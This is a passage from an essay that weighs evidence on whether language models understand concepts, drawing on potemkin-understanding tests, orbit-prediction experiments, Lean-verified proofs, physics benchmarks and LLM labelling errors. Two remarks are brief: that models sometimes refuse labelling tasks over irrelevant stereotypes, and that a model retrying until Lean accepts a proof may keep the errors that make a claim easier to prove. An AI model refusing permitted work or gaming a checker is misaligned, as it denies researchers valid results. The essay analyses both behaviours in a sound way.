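A haiku has three lines of five, seven and five syllables. A student who thinks the middle line has eight will give the wrong definition, write haikus with eight syllables in the middle and reject genuine ones, so almost any question about haikus will expose the mistake. Mancoridis and colleagues think exams work because human misunderstandings are like this one. People could in theory misunderstand a concept in countless ways, but in practice they do so in a few systematic ones, so a teacher can rule them all out with a handful of questions.

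To put this formally, take all the strings of text that are relevant to a concept, including possible definitions and possible examples. An interpretation of the concept is a function *f* that gives each string *x* the value 1 if it counts as valid and 0 if it doesn't. One interpretation, *c*, is correct, and *H* is the set of all interpretations that people can have. A keystone set *S* is a minimal set of questions that meets this condition:

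if *f* is in *H* and *f*(*x*) = *c*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *c*

In other words, a person who gets every question in *S* right must understand the concept. The same questions work for language models if models can only misunderstand in the ways people do. If a model can have an interpretation outside *H*, it may get every keystone question right and still be wrong elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them. With haikus it could look like this:

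| Interpretation | "Lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables" as a definition | A 5-7-5 poem | A 5-8-5 poem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Valid | Valid | Not valid |
| Human mistake | Not valid | Not valid | Valid |
| Potemkin | Valid | Not valid | Valid |

Asking for the definition is enough to tell the correct interpretation from the human mistake, but not from the potemkin.

GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When it then had to produce text in the scheme, it chose words that did not rhyme, and when asked about them it seemed to recognise that they didn't. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that no person would give this combination of answers.

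A model's exam score still predicts how it will do on other questions from the same source, but it supports conclusions about other tasks only if potemkins are rare.

The formal definition is too strict to settle that by itself. It requires *f* to match *c* on every string, so a poet who once miscounts a syllable would not count as understanding haikus. The important measure is how often a model that passes the keystone questions fails on the rest.

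### Defining a concept and then using it

To measure this, Mancoridis and colleagues chose 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. They asked seven models to define each one and graded the definitions themselves. The models were Llama 3.3, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL. They got 94.2% of the definitions right, or 211 out of 224. Each model then had to use the concepts in three ways:

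- Classifying meant deciding whether an example was a genuine instance of the concept, such as whether two words form a slant rhyme.
- Generating meant writing a new example that met extra conditions, such as being about friendship and including the word *gravity*.
- Editing meant changing an example so that it became an instance of the concept or stopped being one, for instance by filling in the missing part of a haiku.

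The results below cover only concepts that the model had defined correctly.

| Task | Answers collected | Published "potemkin rate" | Share of answers wrong | Lowest and highest share wrong for any model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying | 2,030 | 0.55 | About 28% | 24% and 33% |
| Generating | 224 | 0.40 | 40% | 23% and 62% |
| Editing | 791 | 0.40 | 40% | 29% and 52% |

The first row differs from the others because random guessing would get half of the classification questions right. Mancoridis and colleagues therefore doubled the error rate for that task, so that 0 means perfect and 1 means no better than guessing. For example, a model that reliably classified 45% of the examples and guessed on the other 55% would get 27.5% of all the examples wrong, and its published rate would be 0.55. But the paper also describes the potemkin rate as the percentage of questions answered incorrectly,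 which could lead readers to think that the models misclassified more than half of the examples.

*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the doubling inflates the numbers and makes the tables harder to interpret. The objection is fair for classification, but the post also wrongly halves the rates for generating and editing, which were never doubled. Each model wrote one example for each of the nine game theory concepts, so rates such as 0.22, 0.56 and 0.78 are two, five and seven ninths.

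The averages also hide large differences between subjects. Across the seven models, an average of about 71% of the generated examples were wrong in game theory, 40% in literary techniques and 16% in psychological biases. The game theory prompts had the hardest extra conditions. One required a three-by-three payoff table with no repeated numbers and an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes, meaning outcomes where nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. Someone who understands Pareto optimality well could still get that wrong in a hurry. One condition for symmetric games is impossible to meet as worded. It forbids any repeated number in the two players' payoffs, but in a symmetric game both players receive the same payoff whenever they choose the same action. This affects at most seven answers. Game theory also accounted for 630 of the 791 edits, so the 40% figure for editing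 mostly describes game theory.

Classification had a different problem, because the labels for psychological biases were partly a matter of judgement. Three psychologists voted on whether posts from a Reddit forum where people ask if they are overreacting showed a given bias. The models disagreed with the majority about 35% of the time. Some of those disagreements are surely mistakes, but a model could understand a concept such as "naive cynicism" and still agree with the psychologist who was outvoted.

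### Whether people have the same gap

The LessWrong post also objects to the idea that anyone who can define a concept must understand it. Students memorise definitions and standard problems to pass exams, and some then can't apply them. Mancoridis and colleagues did not give their tasks to people, so nobody knows the human error rate. Instead, they give selected examples of mistakes that they think someone who understood the concept would not make.

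If this objection is right and people can also define concepts they can't use, then a definition isn't a keystone even for people, and the experiment doesn't show that models misunderstand in ways that humans never do. It still shows that these models often failed to use concepts they had defined correctly. A researcher deciding whether to rely on a model's analysis needs to know about that failure, whether or not people share it.

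Mancoridis and colleagues considered a related worry, that asking for a definition is too short a test. In a simulation, they required a model to define a concept and correctly classify several examples, then checked whether it could answer ten more classification questions. The longer test brought only modest gains.

### Whether a model accepts its own examples

A model that misuses a concept might have a wrong but stable idea of it, like the student with the eight-syllable line, or it might have several conflicting ideas. To tell these apart, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models, including the reasoning models o1-mini and o3-mini, to write five examples and five non-examples of each concept. In a separate query, each model then judged whether what it had written was an instance of the concept.

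The models' judgements contradicted their original intentions in about 11% of the 2,880 cases (0.22 in the published table, which again doubles the rate). The figure was under 2% for o3-mini and 32% for GPT-4o. On game theory, Claude 3.5 Sonnet contradicted itself 52% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. A stable misconception can't explain this, since a model would apply it both when writing and when judging. The inconsistency fits the earlier finding that models contain parallel mechanisms of uneven quality.

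Agreement between a model's own judgements, like agreement between runs, is weak evidence that the judgements are right. DeepSeek-R1 contradicted itself in only 2% of cases but got 52% of its edits wrong. More worryingly, *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) reports that models that applied concepts more consistently when generating and when evaluating also reproduced more of a set of known clinical mistakes, even after controlling for benchmark scores.

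A second automated test went beyond the 32 concepts. After answering an exam question correctly, a model wrote related questions, answered them and graded its answers. One Claude model wrote a question about how two people are related if one's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers. It correctly answered that they were third cousins, but did not accept that answer when grading. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that every such conflict involves at least one error, in the answer or in the grade, and that the test misses cases where a model approves a wrong answer. They therefore call the conflict rate of 31% (0.62 after doubling) a lower bound. However, the models also had to plant subtle errors in their answers and then detect them, so some conflicts may only mean that a model failed to plant a real error.

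### Newer models

The models in the main test date from 2024 and early 2025, so their error rates are a poor guide to those of current models. Later experiments have looked for similar gaps in other tasks. They can show whether the problem persists, but not how the potemkin rate has changed.

*Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) tested models from two generations on a game in which sellers compete for customers spread out over a market. It scored whether a model stated the relevant knowledge correctly and whether it acted correctly. The rates imply that GPT-4.1-mini made a correct statement in 37 of 135 cases and took the correct action in one, while GPT-5-mini made a correct statement in 36 and took the correct action in 20. The newer model acted correctly far more often even though it stated the knowledge correctly about as often. However, both are small models from one company, and neither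 did well.

The gap between stating rules and applying them also appears in tasks with many interacting rules. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) used a program to check every move in puzzles with strict rules. Reasoning models often stated the rules correctly but broke some when they had to satisfy them all together. A person who can recite the rules of chess may also overlook a check, so this looks more like a failure to keep track than a misunderstanding of any single rule. Research analysis often involves interacting rules too, and an analyst working to satisfy one assumption of a regression can miss that it violates another.

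In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can use concepts, without asking for definitions. Each of their 1,600 puzzles shows three pairs of coloured grids. The model has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, such as "turn every object inside a rectangle green", and apply it to ten new grids. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the new grids right, but every model got all ten right in fewer than 24% of the puzzles.

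If a model either knew a puzzle's rule or didn't, and never made a mistake in applying it, it would solve all ten grids in about 63% of the puzzles. If its errors fell at random across all the grids, it would do so in only about 1% (0.63^10). The actual figure is between these, so the models seem to have found the right rule for some puzzles and, for many others, something that works on only some of the grids. A researcher who tested one grid per puzzle could not have distinguished the two cases. Mondorf and colleagues chose models that anyone can download so that others could reproduce the results. The strongest commercial models may do considerably better.

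### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

All these tests require a model to use a concept on roughly the kind of problem the concept is for. Scientists also need to apply concepts to less closely related problems. Johannes Kepler could predict where a planet would be because he had found that planets move in ellipses. Isaac Newton's law of gravitation explained the ellipses, and it could also be used to calculate things that Kepler's account couldn't, such as how strongly the sun pulls on a planet. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict planets' positions, as Kepler did, and then tested whether it had learnt anything like Newton's law.

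Researchers simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a network of the type used in language models to predict each planet's next position from its earlier ones. The network had 109 million adjustable values, which is very small by current standards, and was trained only on coordinates, not text. It predicted positions in new solar systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit.

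Vafa and colleagues then adapted the model to predict forces. According to Newton, the force between the sun and a planet is

*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂/*r*²

where *G* is a constant, *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses and *r* is the distance between them. They gave the model the true forces at 1% of the points along the orbits in our own solar system and trained it further on these. Its predictions for the remaining points were poor. They also trained it on forces from thousands of simulated systems and used symbolic regression, a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers, to find out what law its predictions followed. Five samples of solar systems gave five different laws, none of them Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), in which distance plays no part at all.

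For comparison, they gave a much simpler method the true masses, relative positions and velocities. It predicted each force from the two most similar cases with known forces. Symbolic regression on those predictions recovered Newton's law for all five samples. Nobody would say this method understands gravity. It extrapolated well because someone had chosen the right variables for it.

So the model's accuracy on positions did not carry over to forces, although the same law determines both. Vafa and colleagues conclude that it had learnt a collection of rules of thumb for its original task. They found a similar but less extreme result with the board game Othello. They took a model trained to predict legal moves and adapted it to reconstruct the whole board. It often produced a wrong board that allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. The original training still helped with new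 questions. A model trained first on moves identified which colour had more discs with 95.6% accuracy, against 75.4% for the same kind of model without that training. These results qualify the earlier Othello experiments. The model does keep a record of the board, but that record may be most accurate where it affects which moves are legal.

### How far the orbit result carries

The failure depended partly on how Vafa and colleagues had set up the training. They had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own random starting code, so the model had to learn from scratch which bins were close together. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) showed in *From Kepler to Newton* that it had learnt this only roughly, and a model can't work out distances or forces without accurate positions. They trained new models on plain numerical coordinates, added noise during training so that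 small errors wouldn't build up, and varied how many past positions a model was given.

A model that saw 100 past positions encoded the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly and the force less well. A model that saw only two did the reverse. The reason is that two positions are too few to trace an ellipse, but they are enough for Newton's method. Over a short time step Δ*t*, approximately,

next position = 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (Δ*t*)²

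and gravity determines the acceleration. A model limited to two positions therefore has to compute something equivalent to the force.

Liu and colleagues showed that a general-purpose network can learn Newton's account of orbits from positions alone. But their setting was simpler, since every planet circled the same sun, and they found the force by probing the model's internal activity, which doesn't show that the model would use it on a new task. The models that saw more past positions predicted orbits better, but they did so by fitting ellipses, so a researcher who selected the most accurate model would have passed over the ones that learned Newton's account.

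Unlike the orbit model, general language models were trained on physics textbooks and can state Newton's law. Vafa and colleagues ran a small test on o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, each model was given 450 positions of a planet and the size of the force at ten of them. The prompt described the orbit but called the forces only "outcomes". The masses don't change within a system, so to predict the other outcomes a model only had to work out that the outcome falls with the square of the distance. Most of the predictions were poor. The models evidently didn't apply Newton's law to the numbers, at least without being told that the numbers were forces. The test covered only five solar systems and three models from 2025, so it can't support much more than that, and an agent that could write a program to fit the ten known values would have had an easier task.

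The orbit experiment is therefore weak evidence about how much physics a current model knows. It does illustrate a more general problem, which is that accurate prediction of one outcome doesn't show that a model has captured the process behind it. For example, a model might very accurately fill in missing answers to a survey about spending because it has learnt which answers go together. That doesn't show that it can predict how people would answer after a tax rise.

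### What a correct explanation is worth to an analyst

Queloz and Beckmann warned against treating a model's good explanation as a sign of wider competence, as one might with a person. Figures from Mancoridis and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how little a correct definition shows about whether a model can use a concept. The models defined 94.2% of the concepts correctly, and in the generation task they wrote a correct example for 60% of those. If they had failed on every concept they defined wrongly, which would make definitions as informative as possible, their success rate over all the concepts would have been about 57% (0.942 × 0.60). Knowing that a model had defined a concept correctly would then have raised the estimated chance of a correct example only from 57% to 60%. Definitions were so uninformative because the models got nearly all of them right, including those of concepts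 they couldn't use. Current models may apply concepts far more reliably, but the evidence for that has to come from watching them apply concepts, since earlier models could already define them.

A bad explanation doesn't prove that a model can't do the task, since agents sometimes get correct experimental results and explain them wrongly. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model will properly use a paired *t*-test, which compares two measurements taken on the same people. The researcher can give it several datasets with paired measurements and several without, and count how often it chooses correctly. One of each kind is not enough, because a model with a partial rule will get some of them right.

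## Proofs and calculations that can be checked

Testing a model on similar problems shows how often it is right, but not whether its next answer will be correct. In mathematics, a researcher can often check the answer itself, and the check doesn't depend on how the model found it.

### How a proof checker works

A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules. The examples below use one called Lean. Its user, who may be a person or a model, has to supply definitions, a formal statement and a proof. To show that the square of an even number is even, the user could write the following in Lean's language:

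- a definition: *n* is even if there is a natural number *k* such that *n* = *k* + *k*
- a statement: for every *n*, if *n* is even, then *n* × *n* is even
- a proof: given *k*, take the number *k* × *n*, and note that *n* × *n* = (*k* + *k*) × *n* = *k* × *n* + *k* × *n*

Lean turns the proof into a proof term, an expression that records every step. A small part of Lean called the kernel works out what the term proves and compares this with the statement. If the user had chosen *k* × *k* by mistake, the proof would need *n* × *n* to equal *k* × *k* + *k* × *k*. With *n* = 2 and *k* = 1, this would require 4 to equal 2, so the kernel would reject the proof.

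Lean's kernel checks proofs, and the rest of Lean, which is large, helps users find them. *What is the kernel?* explains that bugs in the rest do no harm, because a reader has to trust only the kernel. The kernel is also small enough for outsiders to write their own version and recheck the results. The same reasoning applies to a language model that writes proofs. Mathematicians who use Lean can rely on their understanding of where the kernel could fail, so they don't need a theory of where the model will.

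Kernels can have bugs too, and a bad enough bug would let a false proof through. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, reports that AI agents are very effective at finding such bugs, and Lean's developers published two accounts of kernel bugs in August 2026. Lean now comes with four additional kernels. Claude wrote one of them under close human supervision, along with a proof that if standard set theory is consistent, so is whatever this kernel accepts. Lean's official kernel checked that proof. A translation of Claude's kernel into another programming language guards against errors in the software that runs the first version. Durán and Formanek left open where the reasons for trusting a computer's results end. Here they end in the assumptions that set theory is consistent and that several separately built programs are unlikely to share a bug.

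### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In November 2026 the number theorist Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line. This gives the best possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) describes the announcement on 20 November, which unusually consisted of a four-page note and a body of Lean code, with no paper. The code had 17 million lines, which would take more than six months to read at one line a second without a break.

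Lean's users checked it in a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies the proof as correct on four grounds:

- The formal statement says what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it.
- The code compiles, as dozens of people confirmed on their own machines.
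- The theorem at the end of the code is exactly the statement in Mathlib. Two independent programs compared them.
- Lean's official kernel and several independent checkers, written in different programming languages, accept the proof.

Loeffler and Stoll had published the formal statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) more than a year earlier, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have adjusted it to suit what they were able to prove.

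The mathematician Michael Rubinstein and several others ran separate checks. Rubinstein writes in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the code also proves the generalised hypothesis for a wider family of functions and assumes only Lean's three standard axioms. On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. It proves the same statements, and all six kernels that Rubinstein ran on it accepted it.

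An explanation that people can follow is taking longer. With the help of three AI systems, Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide to the proof in the style of ordinary number theory. The version of 22 November still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove, though the proof in the Lean code is complete. So mathematicians knew that the Riemann hypothesis was true before they had a readable account of why, much like the physicists with the oracle that Krenn and colleagues imagined. The proof is correct whether or not Claude understood it in any sense. For results of this kind, the critic's premise that reliable analysis requires understanding is false, at least as a claim about whoever finds the proof, though people still had to understand the statement being proved.

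### When the formal statement says something else

*From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) notes that "the kernel only checks proofs, not statements." A statement can look right but mean something different because of a convention in the formal language. In Lean, for example, 2 − 3 is 0 if the numbers are natural numbers, because these don't include negatives and Lean's designers decided that subtraction should stop at 0. Lean's documentation page *Natural numbers* includes a proof that 5 − 10 = 0.

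Suppose an accountant wants to prove that a fund can never be overdrawn, and writes this as "deposits − withdrawals ≥ 0". The statement's meaning depends on the type of number.

| Type of number | Balance after depositing 2 and withdrawing 3 | "Deposits − withdrawals ≥ 0" for all amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Natural numbers | 0 | True, and Lean accepts a one-line proof |
| Integers | −1 | False, so no proof exists |

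The proof in the first row is valid, but the accountant can't learn anything about the fund from it. People make this mistake too. On a forum for Lean users, Homza (2022) reported in *confusing behavior of 'tauto'* that Lean had proved a false statement, and others explained that the statement was true because of how subtraction works in Lean.

A misstatement is much more dangerous when it makes a claim easier to prove than when it makes the claim false. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, gives a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem. It states that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c* when *n* is at least 3. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Nobody could prove it, and the failure would lead someone to look for the mistake. The accountant's error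 made the claim easier to prove, so no failed proof would expose it. A model that keeps trying until Lean accepts something will tend to remove errors that block a proof and leave those that make one easier.

Checking a formal statement can take a great deal of work. When Xena published the post, a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relied on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what that theorem means, and the post's author had not met anyone who had carefully checked the most intricate ones. The author thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is correct is that Axiom's system proved it. This makes sense for errors that would leave a genuine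 group off the list, since the theorem would then be false, but the system could still have proved the theorem with a definition that was too loose.

### Checked proofs that differ from the written ones

Even when the formal statement is right, the formal proof may not follow the written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, asked GPT-6 Astra to turn a flawed proof into Lean code. The proof was meant to show that

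*p*(*x*) = *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1

is never negative when *x* is at least −1. This is true, but the proof factorised *p*(*x*) as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which equals −1 at *x* = 0, where *p*(*x*) is 1. The model produced a valid Lean proof using the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). Anyone who heard only that Lean had accepted the translation might conclude that the original proof was sound.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in a much more important proof. In September 2026 OpenAI released an AI-written proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time. The proof came as a paper with accompanying Lean code. At one point the paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, but the closest result in the Lean code is weaker because it needs five. Elsewhere the code proves a different bound by a different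 method. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, and they don't claim that the paper contains an error. But a mathematician who wants to use the four-derivative bound in other work can't cite the Lean code for it and has to check the paper's argument.

They also argue that no program can translate mathematics faithfully in every case. A textbook might define *n* as the smallest natural number for which a certain equation has no solution in natural numbers, set *r* = 1/(*n* + 1), and then remark that (*r* + 1)² = *r*² + 2*r* + 1. If the equation is *x* + *y* = *n*, there is always a solution (*x* = *n* and *y* = 0), so no such *n* exists and *r* is undefined. But Lean's function for finding the smallest member of a set returns 0 if the set is empty, so a careless translation gives *n* = 0 and *r* = 1, and Lean accepts the remark. For some families of equations,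 no program can always determine whether such an *n* exists. This is a worst case, though, and people have no general method for it either, so it is little evidence of how often models will mistranslate ordinary papers.

A failure at Meta is better evidence of how hard translation is in practice. In spring 2026 the company announced that its system had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean. The accompanying paper reported that 56% of the target statements in one book had been formalised, but Jack McCarthy, one of the Lean users quoted by Bastounis and colleagues, could not find a single one without a fatal error. Meta did check whether the translations were faithful, but left most of the checking to other AI systems.

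Projects with more human review have caught such errors. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) describes a system that sometimes proved weaker or more specialised statements than intended, and human reviewers checked a plan of the mathematics against the theorems' intended meaning. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) presents a tool for such review that matches the theorems in a paper with Lean code and traces whether their proofs are complete.

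### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. It later withdrew three because of a sign error, and none of the three had code. This is weak evidence that Lean catches such mistakes, because three papers picked at random would have had about a 17% chance (0.55³) of all lacking code. The withdrawals also can't be used to calculate an error rate for the papers without code, since others may contain errors that haven't led to a withdrawal.

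A paper can come with code that doesn't check its main result. By Xena's count, the code for about 38 of 290 theorems doesn't state the paper's main result, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. One of the papers contains a claimed proof of Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is one of the paper's corollaries. As of mid-November, nobody had systematically tested whether the rest of the code proves what the papers state, though the post's author had no reason to think it would fail.

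Formal checking can find errors that informal review misses. *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026) reports that several AI systems reviewed a proof and missed gaps in two of its cases. GPT-5.6-Sol then began to write the proof in Lean, which exposed the gaps within about a day, and the model repaired them. After eight days it had formalised almost the whole paper, but someone had to compare the code with the manuscript to find that two branches of the main theorem still relied on assumptions the paper didn't make. Further work removed these assumptions.

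### Physics calculations with known answers

Most calculations in science don't come with a formal proof. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested how often AI agents get such calculations right in theoretical physics. They asked specialists for problems that related to current research, had no published solution, and had answers that were easy to verify but hard to guess. Some specialists took unpublished calculations from their notes. More often they altered a problem from one of their recent papers, so that a solver had to find the original method, reconstruct it and adapt it. One of the 50 problems is to redo a calculation about black holes in a five-dimensional spacetime for four dimensions. Solving it took one of the original paper's authors about a day.

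An answer in symbols can take many equivalent forms, so the researchers added numerical values to the questions and scored only the final numbers, not the reasoning. Each agent attempted every problem once with web access and once without, and could write and run programs both times.

| Agent | Correct out of 50 with web access | Correct out of 50 without | Output with web access, in millions of tokens |
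|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 | 0.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 | 7.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 | 5.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 | 23.0 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 | 9.7 |

With web access, Astra failed only on a problem that no agent solved, which asked for a differential equation that would produce a given curve. The researchers initially marked several of its other answers wrong, but the specialists then found subtle errors in their own solutions, and each time Astra's answer matched the corrected one. The original answer key therefore contained more mistakes than Astra made. Some of the specialists had used AI to help solve their problems, so they and Astra may have made some of the same mistakes, which the recheck could have missed because their answers would have matched.

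Models other than Astra have also produced strong results in this field. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that twelve models got more than 95% of a set of quantum field theory calculations right.

A physicist with a new problem has no answer key, so can rely only on the agent's success rate. The 50 problems weren't a random sample of such calculations, because the organisers invited experts they knew and some fields supply more calculations with checkable answers than others. Even if the sample had been random, Astra's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 89% to nearly 100%. The rate also applies only to well-defined problems, in which someone has already decided what to calculate. It doesn't cover building a theory, or choosing a question worth asking and turning it into a calculation. It also doesn't cover noticing that a problem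 is too hard and finding an easier one that is equally interesting. Chandra and colleagues have the impression, from experience, that current agents are poor at this. As of October 2026, agents working alone had made no notable breakthrough in theoretical physics.

### Understanding, or search and checking

These successes could be evidence that models have functional understanding of mathematics and physics. A sceptic could reply that the models try many things and keep whatever passes a check, which works only for what the sociologist Harry Collins calls closed problems. Someone with a proof that Lean has accepted doesn't need to settle this, because Lean's kernel checks the proof in the same way however it was produced. The question matters to anyone who wants to use the same model where no check exists, because understanding should carry over to such work better than trial and error.

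A model searching for a proof must have some way to pick out promising steps. If a proof had 100 steps and there were ten options at each, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ possible proofs, far too many for any computer to try. The model could be relying on a grasp of the concepts or on a large stock of techniques that happen to suit published problems.

The physics results favour the first possibility for Astra, the most accurate agent. Astra could not check its final answers against the key, and it wrote the least, about 18,000 tokens per problem with web access, compared with about 460,000 for DeepSeek. An agent that relied on trial and error during the test would probably write a lot. However, the trial and error could have happened during training, if Astra's developers rewarded it for answers that passed a check. Some weaker agents failed as the stochastic parrot view predicts. On the black hole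 problem, Gemini and GLM found the original paper and used its five-dimensional formulas, although the question was about four dimensions.

The gaps that several AI reviewers missed are evidence for the opposite view. AI systems reading informally had not found the fault in an argument, but GPT-5.6-Sol could repair the argument once the attempt to formalise it had exposed the fault. Human referees also miss gaps, so this doesn't show that the models lack something people have.

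Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving an agent the same problems with and without the means to check its work. Chandra and colleagues didn't test this, because they took away web access but still let the agents run programs. If accuracy fell sharply without any tools, checking would explain most of the agent's accuracy. Some drop would be compatible with understanding, since physicists also do worse without a computer.

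Researchers could also change the assumptions of a known problem and ask what follows. *PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave five models 63 problems that asked them to derive published results and 43 that asked for the consequences of altered theoretical conditions. Scores ranged from 49% to 68% on the published results and, without outside sources, from 19% to 74% on the altered problems. The scores don't show which kind is harder, because the two sets contain different problems. But the much wider spread on the altered problems suggests that models differ more in how well they handle changed assumptions than in how well they reproduce known derivations. With tools, four of the five models completed more of the altered problems, but conceptual errors and missing arguments persisted.

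Another good test would mix problems that have no answer with ordinary ones. An agent that understands a problem should notice when the quantity it asks for doesn't exist, while one that only looks for something that passes a check may fill in a default value, like the translation that set *r* to 1. The ordinary problems are necessary because an agent could otherwise score well by rejecting too much. Without web access, Astra wrongly dismissed two of the 50 physics problems as impossible.

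## Labelling texts for statistical studies

A proof checker can confirm a result regardless of how a model found it, but most research has no comparable check. A political scientist who wants to know whether one party talks about the economy more than another may have a model label 10,000 speeches. Checking every label would require reading all the speeches.

Researchers usually write a definition of an economic speech and have the model answer yes or no to whether each speech meets it. They then use the labels in a regression to estimate how the share of economic speeches varies with the party, the year or the speaker's age. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) compares the model's role to that of a trained coder who follows a codebook. Errors in the labels matter only if they change the result of the regression.

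### How accurate labels produce a false result

In the earlier headache example, missed cases created a false drug effect. False alarms can also create false effects. Suppose that 30% of each of two parties' speeches are economic, and that the model catches 90% of these in both parties. It also wrongly labels as economic 5% of party A's other speeches and 15% of party B's, perhaps because party B often talks about "investing" in families.

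| | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly economic | 30% | 30% |
| Economic and caught | 27% | 27% |
| Not economic but flagged | 3.5% | 10.5% |
| Share the model reports | 30.5% | 37.5% |
| Accuracy | 93.5% | 86.5% |

The parties don't differ, but the model's labels show a gap of 7 points. If both parties gave the same number of speeches, the model's accuracy is 90%, which many researchers would consider good. Collecting more speeches makes things worse, because it narrows the confidence interval around the wrong number. The 95% interval for the gap is about 3 to 11 points with 1,000 speeches from each party, and about 6 to 8 points with 10,000 from each.

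Errors that occur at the same rates in both parties can't create a gap. A model that catches a share *s* of the economic speeches and wrongly flags a share *f* of the others reports

reported share = *s* × true share + *f* × (1 − true share)

so the reported gap is (*s* − *f*) times the true gap. If *s* is 90% and *f* is 5%, a true gap of 10 points appears as 8.5, and a true gap of zero appears as zero.

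A less accurate model can give a better estimate. *Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) showed this with 10,000 simulated patient records, in which a drug raised the log-odds of an adverse reaction by 1, nearly tripling the odds. A labeller with 85% accuracy and random errors gave an estimate of 0.62. Two other labellers were about 94% accurate, but each missed far more reactions in one group of patients than in the other. Their estimates were 0.37 and 1.43.

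*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* warns that even 95% accuracy allows arbitrary bias. The bias is limited in a simple comparison of two groups' shares, but it can still be large. If the groups are the same size, a 5% error rate can create a false gap of at most 10 percentage points. If one group supplies only a tenth of the texts and all the errors fall there, the false gap can reach 50 points. Errors may well concentrate in one group. Argyle and colleagues note that models sometimes refuse a task because the prompt contains a racial stereotype, even an irrelevant one. In a study of hate speech, labels would then be missing mostly from the texts that the study is about.

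Yang and Wang also replaced the human labels in two published studies with labels from eight models that anyone can download. One study was a trial of a literacy programme with 5,494 young pupils. Human graders' scores of the pupils' essays gave an effect of 0.44. Each model's scores also gave a positive and significant effect, but a smaller one, ranging from 0.19 to 0.35. The model that came closest to the graders' estimate had a correlation of 0.65 with their scores, while the highest correlation among the models was 0.73.

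The other study had found that Russian state television mentions Russian officials more often when reporting good economic news than bad. Some models reproduced this result and two reversed it, so the choice of model can determine the conclusion. The reversal doesn't show which labels were right, because the original ones came from crowd workers, who may also have been wrong.

### LLM hacking

Researchers call it LLM hacking when the choice of model, prompt or settings leads to a wrong conclusion, whether someone chose in good faith or to get a certain result. In 2025 a team measured how often this happens by repeating 37 labelling tasks from 21 published social science studies with 18 models. They used the resulting 13 million labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, each comparing two groups of texts. One hypothesis might be that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements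 than Labour ones.

For each hypothesis, the researchers ran the same regression on the human labels and on a model's labels. They counted the model-based conclusion as wrong if the model's labels showed a significant difference where the human labels showed none, showed none where the human labels showed one, or showed one in the opposite direction. The strongest models led to wrong conclusions in about 31% of cases and the smallest in about half. These figures give equal weight to the group of hypotheses with a real difference and the group without one. GPT-4o's labels, for example, showed a difference in 26% of the cases where there was none. Where there was a difference, the labels missed it in 32% of cases and reversed it in 4%.

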